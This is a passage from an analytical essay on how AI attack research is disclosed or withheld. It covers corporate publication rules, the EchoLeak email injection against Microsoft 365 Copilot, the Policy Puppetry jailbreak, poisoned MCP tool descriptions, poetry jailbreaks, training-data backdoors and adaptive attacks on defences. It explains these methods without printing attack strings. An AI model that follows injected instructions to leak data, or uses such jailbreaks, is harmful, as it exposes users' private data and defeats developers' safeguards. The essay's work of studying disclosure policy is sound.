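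There is little sign that DeepMind has relaxed its rules. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the embargo without mentioning any change, and reports that DeepMind now hires about two researchers and engineers for each one who leaves, down from twelve in 2023. Zeki Data, which supplied the figures, suggests that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That is plausible, since researchers need papers to build a career. But the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures blamed rivals' offers of pay and shares, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, so the rules were probably a minor cause.

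### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known researchers on attacks against machine learning, gave a signed account of DeepMind's review a month before the newspaper's story. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he left after seven years because DeepMind's leaders no longer supported high-impact security and privacy research. He said that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing papers through "regardless of what the rules say".

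Carlini argues that research on security flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because the field still has a lot to learn and no single organization can learn it all alone. Carlini also wants scientific papers to be free of publicity and the careful hedging lawyers prefer. This suggests that the disagreement over publication concerned the content of papers as well as their timing, although Carlini chose not to describe specific disputes.

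This account is more useful than the anonymous ones because readers know who wrote it and can consider the author's interests. Some caution is warranted because Carlini was explaining a move to a competitor, but Carlini praises colleagues and immediate managers at DeepMind and blames only its leadership. Carlini also implies that DeepMind's list of publications made its rules look looser than they were, since papers that junior researchers couldn't force through would not appear on it.

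Before joining Anthropic for what was meant to be a year, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there. They seemed to share Carlini's view that companies shouldn't compete on safety and should therefore publish safety research, while keeping quiet about how they train models and build products. Carlini admitted to receiving "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Carlini also warned readers never to trust a company completely.

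Anthropic seems to have kept its word to Carlini. In October 2025 Carlini and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. The same month, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study with Carlini as a co-author. It showed that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in even the largest language model tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* is also evidence that DeepMind's staff could still publish some attacks under its stricter review.

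Neither paper was a hard test of Anthropic's openness, because the first attacked other people's defences and the second attacked models that the researchers had trained for the purpose. A harder test would be an employee's paper about an attack that still worked on the latest Claude. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for describing the Amazon technique only in general terms and for making outsiders wait for its written confirmation, but neither practice fits the description "open by default".

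### A published attack on a rival

A developer's employees can publish an attack on a competitor, as Carlini did while still at DeepMind. He led *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), written with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University. The paper showed that an ordinary customer could recover the last layer of some commercial language models by querying them. For two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, this cost less than $20. The researchers also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a design detail OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that stealing its last layer would cost under $2,000.

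Before publishing, the team told every company it knew to be vulnerable about the attack, along with some others that might be vulnerable to a variant. It got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, checked the results with OpenAI and then deleted the stolen data. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. At OpenAI's request, the team left GPT-3.5 Turbo's width out of the paper.

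Several things probably made publication possible. The most important may have been that the attack relied on particular features of the companies' services for programmers, which the companies could restrict without retraining a model. They could therefore agree on a point at which publication was reasonably safe, which is much harder to do for a jailbreak.

The attack also affected Google's PaLM 2 model, so OpenAI could hardly see the paper as a hostile act by a competitor. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the company shared the credit. The researchers could leave out the commercially sensitive number without weakening the main result, because they had already shown that the method worked on the ada and babbage models.

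The university authors may have helped too. They didn't need Google's permission to do research, and a company that blocks a joint paper risks a public argument with people it doesn't employ. Carlini's reputation and willingness to push presumably also helped, though DeepMind may also have been easier to persuade in early 2024 than a year later.

A DeepMind researcher who found a new jailbreak for ChatGPT might have trouble getting approval to publish it. OpenAI might block the exact prompt but couldn't promise to stop the next variant, and the paper would embarrass only OpenAI unless the jailbreak also worked on Gemini. The researcher could improve the paper's chances by testing Gemini too and inviting someone from OpenAI to be a co-author. But if the jailbreak worked better on Gemini, DeepMind might object for another reason, since it reportedly also opposes research that makes its own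 models look worse than a rival's.

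## Attack research published as marketing

An AI developer's employees may struggle to publish an attack on a rival's model. A security company with the same attack usually wants to publicize it, because doing so can attract customers, press coverage and even a buyer for the company. This incentive leads companies to publish many attacks they might otherwise have kept private. It also affects which attacks people hear about and how serious they sound.

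### From discovery to product

These announcements tend to follow the same steps. A company's researchers find an attack, tell the maker of the affected product, and give the attack a memorable name. Once there is a fix, they describe the attack in a blog post or conference talk and mention that their company's product stops attacks of this kind.

EchoLeak went through all of these steps. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads a company's emails and files. Aim Security, an Israeli start-up, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee a single email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass private data to the attacker. This is called a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click anything.

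Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finalized a patch in May, and Aim published on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

The company published its own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia explains the attack step by step and prints parts of the malicious email, but leaves out most of the email's instructions, which puts the post at about Level 3 on the disclosure scale. Outsiders could not rerun the attack on Copilot after the patch, but Microsoft's confirmation is good evidence that the flaw was real. At the end, Ravia recommends a guardrail that Aim had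 built from the findings. Copilot's users no longer needed it for this flaw, but Ravia argues that other AI applications have similar weaknesses.

### Announcements with no patch to wait for

In April 2025 HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, announced a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested it on 21 models from eight companies and marked all 21 as vulnerable, three of them only after small changes to the prompt. They printed the complete prompt template along with sample requests about anthrax and uranium, which is Level 4. They don't mention warning the eight companies or getting a response, though HiddenLayer may have contacted them privately.

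The publicity was well organized. Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) has the same date as HiddenLayer's post, and HiddenLayer put a copy of the article on its own website. Two weeks later, according to attendee sushantvema's notes, *Policy Puppetry* (2025), the company held a webinar called "The First Universal Bypass of Major LLMs".

Three weeks before HiddenLayer's post, the ETH Zurich spinout Invariant Labs published its warning about instructions hidden in tool descriptions. The warning concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools, whose users seldom see the full descriptions. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with the coding assistant Cursor, which handed over a user's login keys in one and sent the user's emails to the attacker in the other. Invariant published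 working examples and, like HiddenLayer, did not mention notifying the affected companies in advance or hearing back from them. It also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, but both experiments it described used Cursor.

Immediate publication is easier to defend for Invariant's warning about poisoned tool descriptions than for HiddenLayer's post on Policy Puppetry. Anyone who read the warning could stop installing tools from strangers, but readers of HiddenLayer's post could do very little in response, and the template it contained could be misused.

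Aim may also have had a commercial reason to wait. By waiting, it could announce a flaw that Microsoft had confirmed and that had a CVE number, which is much more convincing to customers than a start-up's unsupported claim. HiddenLayer could expect less from waiting, since developers seldom treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. If developers publicly confirmed serious jailbreaks, security companies would have a commercial reason to wait for that confirmation before publishing.

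### Success rates without the poems

In November 2025 Icaro Lab, a group in Rome, reported that models which refuse a harmful request written in prose will often answer it when it is written in verse. Seven of the ten authors list an affiliation with DexAI, which MLex describes as an AI safety evaluation company. MLex calls Icaro Lab a joint project of DexAI and Sapienza University, while Euronews (2025) calls it an initiative of DexAI.

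For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request, and tried each poem once on 25 models from nine companies. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. The rate ranged from 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% for GPT-5 nano. The team then had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests from MLCommons into verse. Across all 25 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose to 43% for the verse.

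The paper contains none of the poems, only a harmless imitation about baking a cake, so it is at Level 2. The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share and that writing them is "probably easier than one might think", according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database. They also planned to open a public poetry challenge within weeks, which seems somewhat inconsistent with that concern.

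The researchers warned all nine companies before publishing. Only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. The researchers offered the companies their data, according to Fanatical Futurist's *New research finds AI guardrails can be broken using poetry* (2026).

Other researchers can test the general idea, and *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied it to Portuguese within weeks. But they can't check the 62% figure without the poems. They also can't exactly repeat the larger experiment, because the model that wrote the verse used five of the withheld poems as style examples. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, Schneier wrote that the team "should release their data".

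Some problems are visible without the poems. The title calls the attack universal, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the MLCommons requests in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%). The reported success rates for verse are up to 18 times higher than for prose in the abstract, but only up to three times higher in the introduction. The factor of 18 comes from a single model that rarely failed on prose, and the overall increase was about fivefold. The team reports no results for prose versions of its own 20 poems, so readers cannot tell how much the verse contributed to the 62% success rate.

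Three AI models judged whether the answers were unsafe, and all three were among the 25 models tested. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, yet conclude that their conservative approach probably made their own figures too low. They count an answer as unsafe if it goes along with a harmful request, even if it contains nothing usable.

The main finding probably still holds, because the same judges graded the prose and the verse, and a rise from 8% to 43% is very large. A reader commenting on Schneier's post reported that the critic David Gerard called the paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper". That seems too harsh, since the paper gives results for every model and lists many of its limitations. But DexAI does have a commercial interest in the result. According to MLex, the researchers concluded that leading developers' safety features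 fall short of what EU law requires, and an evaluation company like DexAI can expect more work if developers and regulators agree.

### How a sales motive can distort findings

Readers need both the attack strings and the success rates to judge how dangerous an attack is. HiddenLayer and Invariant published the strings but not the success rates, and the DexAI group did the reverse.

c-daniele (2025), in *Policy Puppetry Prompt Injection*, was able to experiment with HiddenLayer's technique because the details were public. But HiddenLayer's results are a column of yeses, with no record of how many attempts each took. If a prompt works only 5% of the time, someone who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. A "yes" for every model could therefore describe a very reliable attack or quite a poor one.

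Companies also like to be first. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called it an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia explains that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at something malicious, or tightly limited what the attacker could steal. It may well be fair to call EchoLeak the "first zero-click attack on a major AI assistant", but the broader claim isn't fair.

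McCauley and colleagues write that earlier jailbreaks were not universal and almost never transferred between models. But "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", a 2023 paper from Carnegie Mellon, had already described its attack as both. That attack rarely worked on Claude 2, so one that worked on every major model would still have been a real advance.

A company can easily inflate an attack's severity by describing the worst case without measuring it. McCauley and colleagues write that "anyone with a keyboard" can now ask how to make anthrax and that attackers can have "complete control over any model". They show that models produced forbidden text, but not that the text was accurate or told anyone more than a search engine would. SecurityWeek reported HiddenLayer's claim as fact in its headline, *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’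 Prompt Injection Attack*, and attributed it to the company only in the text, which fewer people will see.

The hardest distortion to detect is in which attacks a company chooses to publish. Suppose a company finds 20 attacks and its guardrail blocks 12 of them. If it announces five, all from those 12, readers will see a product that stops every attack announced, though it misses 40% of the attacks the company knows about. None of the announcements would be false. HiddenLayer tested 21 models from other companies, but for its own platform it offered one screenshot of the software detecting the attack. Aim and Invariant recommended their products without saying how often those products work. To its credit, Invariant also suggested showing users the full tool descriptions and checking that they haven't changed, neither of which requires buying anything from Invariant.

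### Licences that forbid published tests

Customers could correct these distortions by publishing their own tests, but some software licences forbid it. These terms are often called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Security companies have used them too. In 2002 New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, over a term that forbade customers to publish reviews or test results without permission. A state court ruled against the company the following year.

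A vendor can have a fair reason to object to a test. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked a US court to stop NSS Labs, a testing firm, from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's software, partly because NSS had allegedly broken the terms of use. The court refused and NSS published. Two years later, as part of a settlement, NSS withdrew the results and admitted that it had not configured the software properly. A clause in the terms of use that gave vendors a few weeks to point out such mistakes would solve this problem without letting them suppress bad results.

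Large customers negotiate their contracts privately, so it is hard to say how many companies that sell AI guardrails have similar terms. Bans would be particularly harmful in this market because buyers have little other evidence to judge products by. Check Point (2025) advertises that Lakera's products detect more than 98% of attacks with less than 0.5% false alarms, but doesn't name the test. Such figures depend heavily on which attacks the test includes, and attacks tailored to a particular defence usually succeed much more often.

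Mindgard's founder has published tests of other companies' guardrails, but Mindgard gains when those guardrails fail. Customers have less reason to overstate or understate how well guardrails work, so banning them from publishing their results removes some of the most trustworthy evidence.

### What buyers paid in 2025

Founders of AI security companies can also hope to sell the business. In 2025, larger security companies bought Lakera, Prompt Security, Aim and Apex. Check Point (2026) and SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025) give the prices those buyers paid for Lakera and Prompt Security. Earlier estimates in Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* and SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) were much higher. Aim's price is known only from estimates, in The Times of Israel's *Israeli cyber unicorn Cato snaps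 up Tel Aviv AI security startup* and Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security*. The figure for Apex comes from Calcalist's *Tenable acquires Sam Altman-backed Apex for over $105 million*.

| Company | Buyer | Disclosed by the buyer | Estimated or reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Check Point | About $190 million in net cash | $300 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $180 million in cash and shares | $250 million to $300 million |
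| Aim Security | Cato Networks | Not disclosed | $350 million to $375 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | No figure in the announcement coverage | Over $105 million |

The disclosed prices are between 60% and 72% of the estimates. Check Point's figure may exclude shares or later payments to staff, which could explain part of the gap. If the estimates for Aim were too high by the same proportion, Cato paid between $210 million and $270 million. Two deals are weak evidence for such a correction, but they are a good reason to treat the $350 million figure with caution.

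Even the lower figures are large for such young companies. Aim had raised $10 million by its public launch in January 2024 and another $18 million in June 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*. Apex had raised $8.6 million.

Aim was sold to Cato less than three months after announcing EchoLeak, but it is unclear how much the discovery contributed to the sale. Converge Digest's *Cato Networks Acquires Aim Security to Secure Enterprise AI* mentions EchoLeak in its account of the deal, so the discovery evidently added to Aim's reputation. Cato also got a product, customers and a team, and nobody outside the negotiations knows when they began or what Cato would have paid without EchoLeak. Other AI security companies were in demand too. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists several other purchases, including Protect AI for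 $650 million, and argues that established security companies were buying AI security products to avoid building their own.

The price Check Point paid for Lakera is similarly hard to break down. Check Point praised Lakera's research team and the 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf. If it had paid only for the patterns, each would have cost about $2.40. They must have been worth less than that, since Lakera also had two main products, about 70 employees and large corporate customers.

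The possibility of a sale can influence what companies publish, whatever caused these four sales. Suppose a famous announcement raises a start-up's chance of a $180 million sale by one percentage point. The announcement is then worth an average of $1.8 million to the owners, or 120 times the top bounty at 0DIN. Publicity can therefore be the most profitable use of an attack even if it is unlikely to attract a buyer.

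### The case for publicity

A company that wants attention has to show people something, so the marketing motive counteracts the temptation to keep attacks in a private library. These announcements are also free to read and often written for the people who have to respond. Willison, who had nothing to sell, called the problem Invariant described "a huge issue". Someone connecting tools to an agent in April 2025 was better off with a warning that ended in a sales pitch than with no warning.

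Company posts can also reach the public before academic work does. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the Copilot attack, appeared in September, three months after Aim's post. The comparison is a little unfair because the case study drew on what Aim had published, but Aim's decision to go public also gave the academics something to study.

EchoLeak is also the best example of a real fix. Microsoft closed a serious hole in a widely used product before anyone is known to have exploited it, because Aim, which had a guardrail to sell, had gone looking for flaws. Aim then waited about five months after its report to publish, well beyond the usual 90 days. The benefits of Policy Puppetry are less clear. McCauley and colleagues describe the weakness as difficult to patch, so publishing the template gave attackers a method they could use immediately, before developers could fix the problem.

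Academics also want attention, and the Carnegie Mellon team got plenty for its 2023 attack. But its paper included success rates for each model, which made the claims much easier to check. HiddenLayer could have published similar figures for the 21 models it covered, and this would have weakened its post as an advertisement only if the figures were disappointing.

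## What withholding costs, what it protects and which rules could balance the two

HiddenLayer published a jailbreak that it described as difficult to patch, while Aim waited for Microsoft's fix before publishing EchoLeak. Both companies wanted publicity, but Aim's post carried much less risk. The risk depended on who could use the information and what they could do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general way to think about these factors.

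### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a finding can help some people misuse a technology and help others prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the balance between these effects depends largely on three factors.

- Independent discovery: publishing gives attackers little if they would have found the information anyway.
- Ability to absorb the information: some findings are useless to anyone without the skill, time or equipment to apply them, and this limits defenders as well as attackers.
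- Whether a fix exists: defenders gain most when they can find an adequate fix and get it to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws are often easy to fix, because the maker can write a patch and send it out. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted computer security's conclusions about openness without checking that the same conditions hold for AI.

Suppose a stranger can trick a hosted email assistant into forwarding a user's files. The developer can protect every user at once by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. Publishing the attack after that fix gives readers little they can misuse and shows the makers of similar assistants what to check.

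A jailbreak that transfers across models does badly on the same test. Attackers can use it immediately, since anyone can paste the text. Software flaws take more work to exploit. In one collection of exploits, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. Each developer has to build its own defence against the jailbreak, which small developers may not have the staff to do, and the defence may miss the next variant. No fix reaches the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

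The table uses invented numbers to show how the three conditions interact. It assumes there are 100 would-be attackers, and that publication gives the attack to half of those who would not have found it themselves. A fix for the email assistant stops 99% of attackers. Developers who hear about the jailbreak privately can stop 40% of attackers, and publication raises this to 60% by bringing in other developers and researchers. The last three columns show how many attackers succeed.

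| Attack | Attackers who would find it anyway | Nobody is told | Only developers are told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched application flaw | 20 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Transferable jailbreak | 20 | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| The same jailbreak, easily rediscovered | 80 | 80 | 48 | 36 |

Publishing the application flaw after the fix does almost no harm, so even a modest benefit to other developers justifies it. Publishing the first jailbreak does twice as much harm as telling developers privately, and slightly more than telling nobody. But if 80 of the attackers would have found the jailbreak anyway, publication does the least harm. With these numbers, that is true whenever more than half of the attackers would have found it.

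The result also depends on how much publication improves the defence. If publication added nothing to the 40%, telling developers privately would always be better. People who want to publish a working jailbreak therefore need to explain which defenders they couldn't have told privately.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same software flaw, and their answers were quite different. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, used a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 to check how many of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The share was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years.

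*Taking Stock*, a Harvard paper by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), used reports that software makers had received to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second person reported it before it became public. Of more than 2,600 flaws, most of them serious, 12.7% were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

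The gap looked wider at first, because the original version of the Harvard paper put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers then found that some duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They removed these and published lower figures that October.

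Herr and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to data and methods, which seems right. Common tools can often find the flaws that people report to Google, so others using those tools will find them too. The private collection came from professionals who wanted flaws that would last. Ablon and Bogart suggest that these professionals look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report what they find.

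The 5.76% figure also understates the risk to a new secret. A quarter of the exploits in the RAND data lasted no more than about a year and a half, which is much shorter than a loss of 6% a year would suggest. The difference probably arises because a stockpile accumulates old exploits that have already proved hard to find. Some of the short-lived exploits may also have become public in other ways, such as disclosure by their finders.

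Neither study could measure the most important rediscoveries, those by hostile agencies that find the same flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about these secret rediscoveries. The Harvard figures also leave them out, because spy agencies don't report the flaws they find to companies like Google.

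A low rediscovery rate is also ambiguous. Ablon and Bogart note that it could mean flaws are very hard to find, or that there are so many that two people seldom find the same one. Secrecy protects users fairly well if flaws are hard to find. Jailbreaks seem much closer to the second case, where fixing one flaw does little for users because an attacker will find another.

AI has since changed how people find software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, said in April 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day in about two years. Duplicate bug reports from different people now arrived daily, which had "never happened before" (quoted by Willison, 2026). The following month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports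 have made the Linux security mailing*.

Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* rules, people should now treat any bug they found with AI's help as public. They should mention that they have code to reproduce it, but not post the code. The reasoning matches Shevlane and Dafoe's first condition, since a private report achieves little if several other people found the same bug that day. Withholding the code still leaves attackers with some work to do.

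No comparable rediscovery rate exists for attacks on AI models. The best evidence is probably Gray Swan's 2026 contest, where different people seldom produced near-identical attacks, yet all the attempts fitted into 27 strategies. People therefore rarely find the same attack string but very often find the same general strategy. A company can reasonably say that nobody else has its strings, but it is much less likely to be the only one that knows the strategy behind them.

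0DIN could supply a better figure. It has to track duplicates to split bounties, so it could publish the share of jailbreaks that a second person reported within 90 days, without revealing any of them.

### What secrecy costs science

Other researchers can't repeat an experiment on attacks they can't obtain, such as the DexAI group's poems. A description of the method helps them write their own poems, but a failed replication would prove little, because the original team could say the new poems were worse.

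Secrecy also affects how researchers test defences. The easiest choice is to use an old public collection of attacks, but a defence may look strong against these because its inventor has seen them before, or because they no longer work well on any model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. The researchers broke 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They used adaptive attacks, which take account of how a defence works and are refined until they get through. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

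In a standard public test, fixed attacks succeeded against SecAlign, Meta's injection-resistant model, 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time. New attacks from Microsoft's contest, which nobody had adapted to SecAlign, succeeded 32% of the time. The contest used a different task, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the other two, but the results suggest that new attacks expose some of a defence's weakness and adaptive attacks expose much more.

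Commercial defences did no better. Adaptive attacks bypassed filters from Google and Protect AI more than 90% of the time and succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method developed by Gray Swan's Andy Zou and others. These results are over a year old, and the companies may have improved their products since.

Publishing private attack libraries would help with replication, but much less with testing defences. Even a recent library is a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on any fixed set. Within a few months, developers would have trained on the released attacks, and low attack success rates would again be very weak evidence that a defence works. Researchers need new attack methods more than old attack strings, and they need permission to try those methods on real products. The warning about fixed sets also applies to companies that use their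 private libraries to show how good their own guardrails are.

People were still better than programs at attacking AI systems in 2025. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every case. In a subset where the two could be compared, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Contest operators like Gray Swan therefore had collections of human attacks that gave them an advantage over a university lab with a good program. Automated attackers have probably improved a lot since then, which would reduce that advantage.

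Tests of MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden instruction, give a rough idea of how much secrecy can protect a defence. An automated attack that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would have stopped some attacks, but far too few to make the defence safe.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their automated attack, but published it because they thought people would otherwise keep deploying defences that only appear to work. This is a good reason, but the decision was also easier for them than for most. The paper mainly embarrassed the inventors of defences, and many of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all benefit from knowing which defences fail.

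### A government study that stayed unpublished

Public bodies with nothing to sell also withhold research on attacks. In October 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. The participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation, but NIST never published the report on the exercise.

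WIRED revealed this in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents, including this one, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The sources were anonymous, so the motive is less certain than the fact that NIST did not publish the report. Concern about misuse would be a weak explanation, because NIST could have left out the attack strings and still reported which kinds of attack worked.

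The public has a number and a few examples, which is about Level 1 on the disclosure scale. A company that hid a report like this would obviously be suspected of protecting its sales. Here the reported reason was politics, but the effect on other researchers was the same. NIST still publishes some work on security flaws, and three of its researchers helped write a large study of AI and software vulnerabilities published in November 2026. But the episode is a warning against any remedy that relies on one government agency to decide what the public hears.

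### Remedies and who would enforce them

Most proposals for balancing secrecy and openness try to change incentives. They differ in whose incentives they target and whether they are enforceable.

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | Who would enforce it | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication deadlines | Developers gain less by stalling | Finders and coordinators | Widely for software, partly for AI applications, rarely for models |
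| Delayed release of attack libraries | Companies keep a head start but not a permanent secret | Contest sponsors, research funders, large customers | Only case by case |
| Controlled access for researchers | Companies can allow checks without helping rivals | Mostly the companies themselves; ideally a neutral body | In part |
| Declarations of withheld attacks and financial ties | Silence becomes visible | Conferences and journals | Yes for ties, hardly at all for withheld attacks |
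| The 2025 flaw-disclosure proposal | Researchers risk less by reporting | Developers, voluntarily | In part |
| FLARE-AI | Reporting to many developers takes less work | Nobody; it is voluntary | A working demo with some committed partners |

### Deadlines when flaws are plentiful

Deadlines work because a developer that ignores a report knows the flaw will become public anyway. Project Zero and ZDI enforce theirs by publishing, without needing a court or regulator. Some evidence suggests the threat of publication matters for AI too. Organizations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, so they can decide what to handle first. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT's and Google's include this question. A report from a finder who promises indefinite silence may therefore be handled last.

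In June 2026 MLCommons argued that the patch model, in which people find a flaw, fix it and move on, is breaking. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the November study with NIST authors, gives one reason to think so. The usual 90 days of secrecy is based on the assumption that flaws are scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same one before it is patched. AI systems can now find and confirm flaws in real software without human help. Open-weight models, which anyone can run, including criminals, could do the same within months of the leading models.

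The damage has not yet shown up in the public record. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 entries in the CVE catalogue and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack did not noticeably change. It is therefore too early to say that patching has failed for ordinary software, although these records would not include undetected attacks.

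The patch model never suited jailbreaks well, so a single deadline for everything makes little sense. Under a better rule, after 90 days the finder could publish which models failed, how often, and whether the developers had blocked the technique, while keeping the attack string private for longer. This resembles the Linux rule for bugs found with AI. It would warn customers and put some pressure on slow developers, at little risk.

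Finders can enforce such a rule only if they are free to speak. OpenAI's private bounty puts all findings under a non-disclosure agreement, and 0DIN's jailbreak contracts have no end date. Adding an end date to these agreements would do buyers little harm if it let finders publish their results but not the attack strings. Developers might still resist, because the results are what embarrass them.

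### Releasing libraries late

A company can still profit from its attacks before a rule forces it to publish them. In the earlier example of a $20,000 attack, rediscovery, model updates and discounting together reduce the value of future income at a rate of 2.0 a year. If the company had to publish after T years, it would lose a fraction e^(−2T) of the attack's value, or 14% with a one-year delay and 2% with a two-year delay. Companies that depend on fresh attacks should therefore be able to tolerate a two-year rule. If a company opposed such a rule, outsiders could take that as a hint about how long its attacks really last.

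A company has more to lose by publishing attacks on open-weight models, because updates rarely stop those attacks. With an update rate of 0.2 a year instead of 1.0, it would lose 9% of the value by publishing after two years. The attack would also be more likely to still work, so the safety argument for an exception is strongest where secrecy is most profitable. Somebody other than the company should therefore decide on exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart already hold all the attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contest, and they could rerun them on current models each year and report which ones no longer work.

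Nobody can currently force a private company to release its library. But sponsors have some leverage, since Gray Swan's contests depend on prize money and model access from AI developers and on support from government institutes. A sponsor could make a release date a condition of taking part. Developers may not want to, because they also benefit when attacks on their models stay private, so the government institutes are more likely to ask for one.

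### Letting researchers in

Controlled access lets vetted researchers use withheld attacks without publishing them. MLCommons and Gray Swan already offer outsiders some access to their benchmarks, but they set the terms. A company could turn away a researcher who had criticized it and never explain why.

A neutral gatekeeper would be more trustworthy, but it would have to decide who counts as independent. Many of the best attack researchers work for AI developers or have founded security companies. If the gatekeeper excluded them all, it would lose much of the field's expertise, and if it let them in, companies would worry about leaks to competitors.

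One way around this is for researchers to send new defences to the gatekeeper, who would run the library against them and return a success rate but not the attack strings. This protects the company's property and still lets outsiders check its claims. But it would be another fixed test, with all the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues found in such tests.

It is therefore more valuable for guardrail vendors to give independent attackers access than the reverse. Nasr and colleagues ask inventors of defences to release them in a form that others can easily attack. A vendor has little reason to agree if its competitors refuse, because only its own failures would become public. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy guardrails that no outsider has tested and by rejecting contract terms that forbid publishing the results.

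### Declaring what stays private

Existing rules make many researchers declare their shares and fees, but not the findings they have withheld. A conference could ask for both in one paragraph. For example, researchers might write that they had found 214 working attacks, published 12 and would release the rest in January 2028, that they had sent all 214 to the three affected developers, and that one author's company had used 150 of them in a product.

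Such a statement contains nothing an attacker could use. Readers could compare the stated reason for secrecy with what the authors did, and would easily notice a missed release date. Authors could lie about the numbers, but a false statement to a conference is riskier than silence because a co-author or former employee might expose it.

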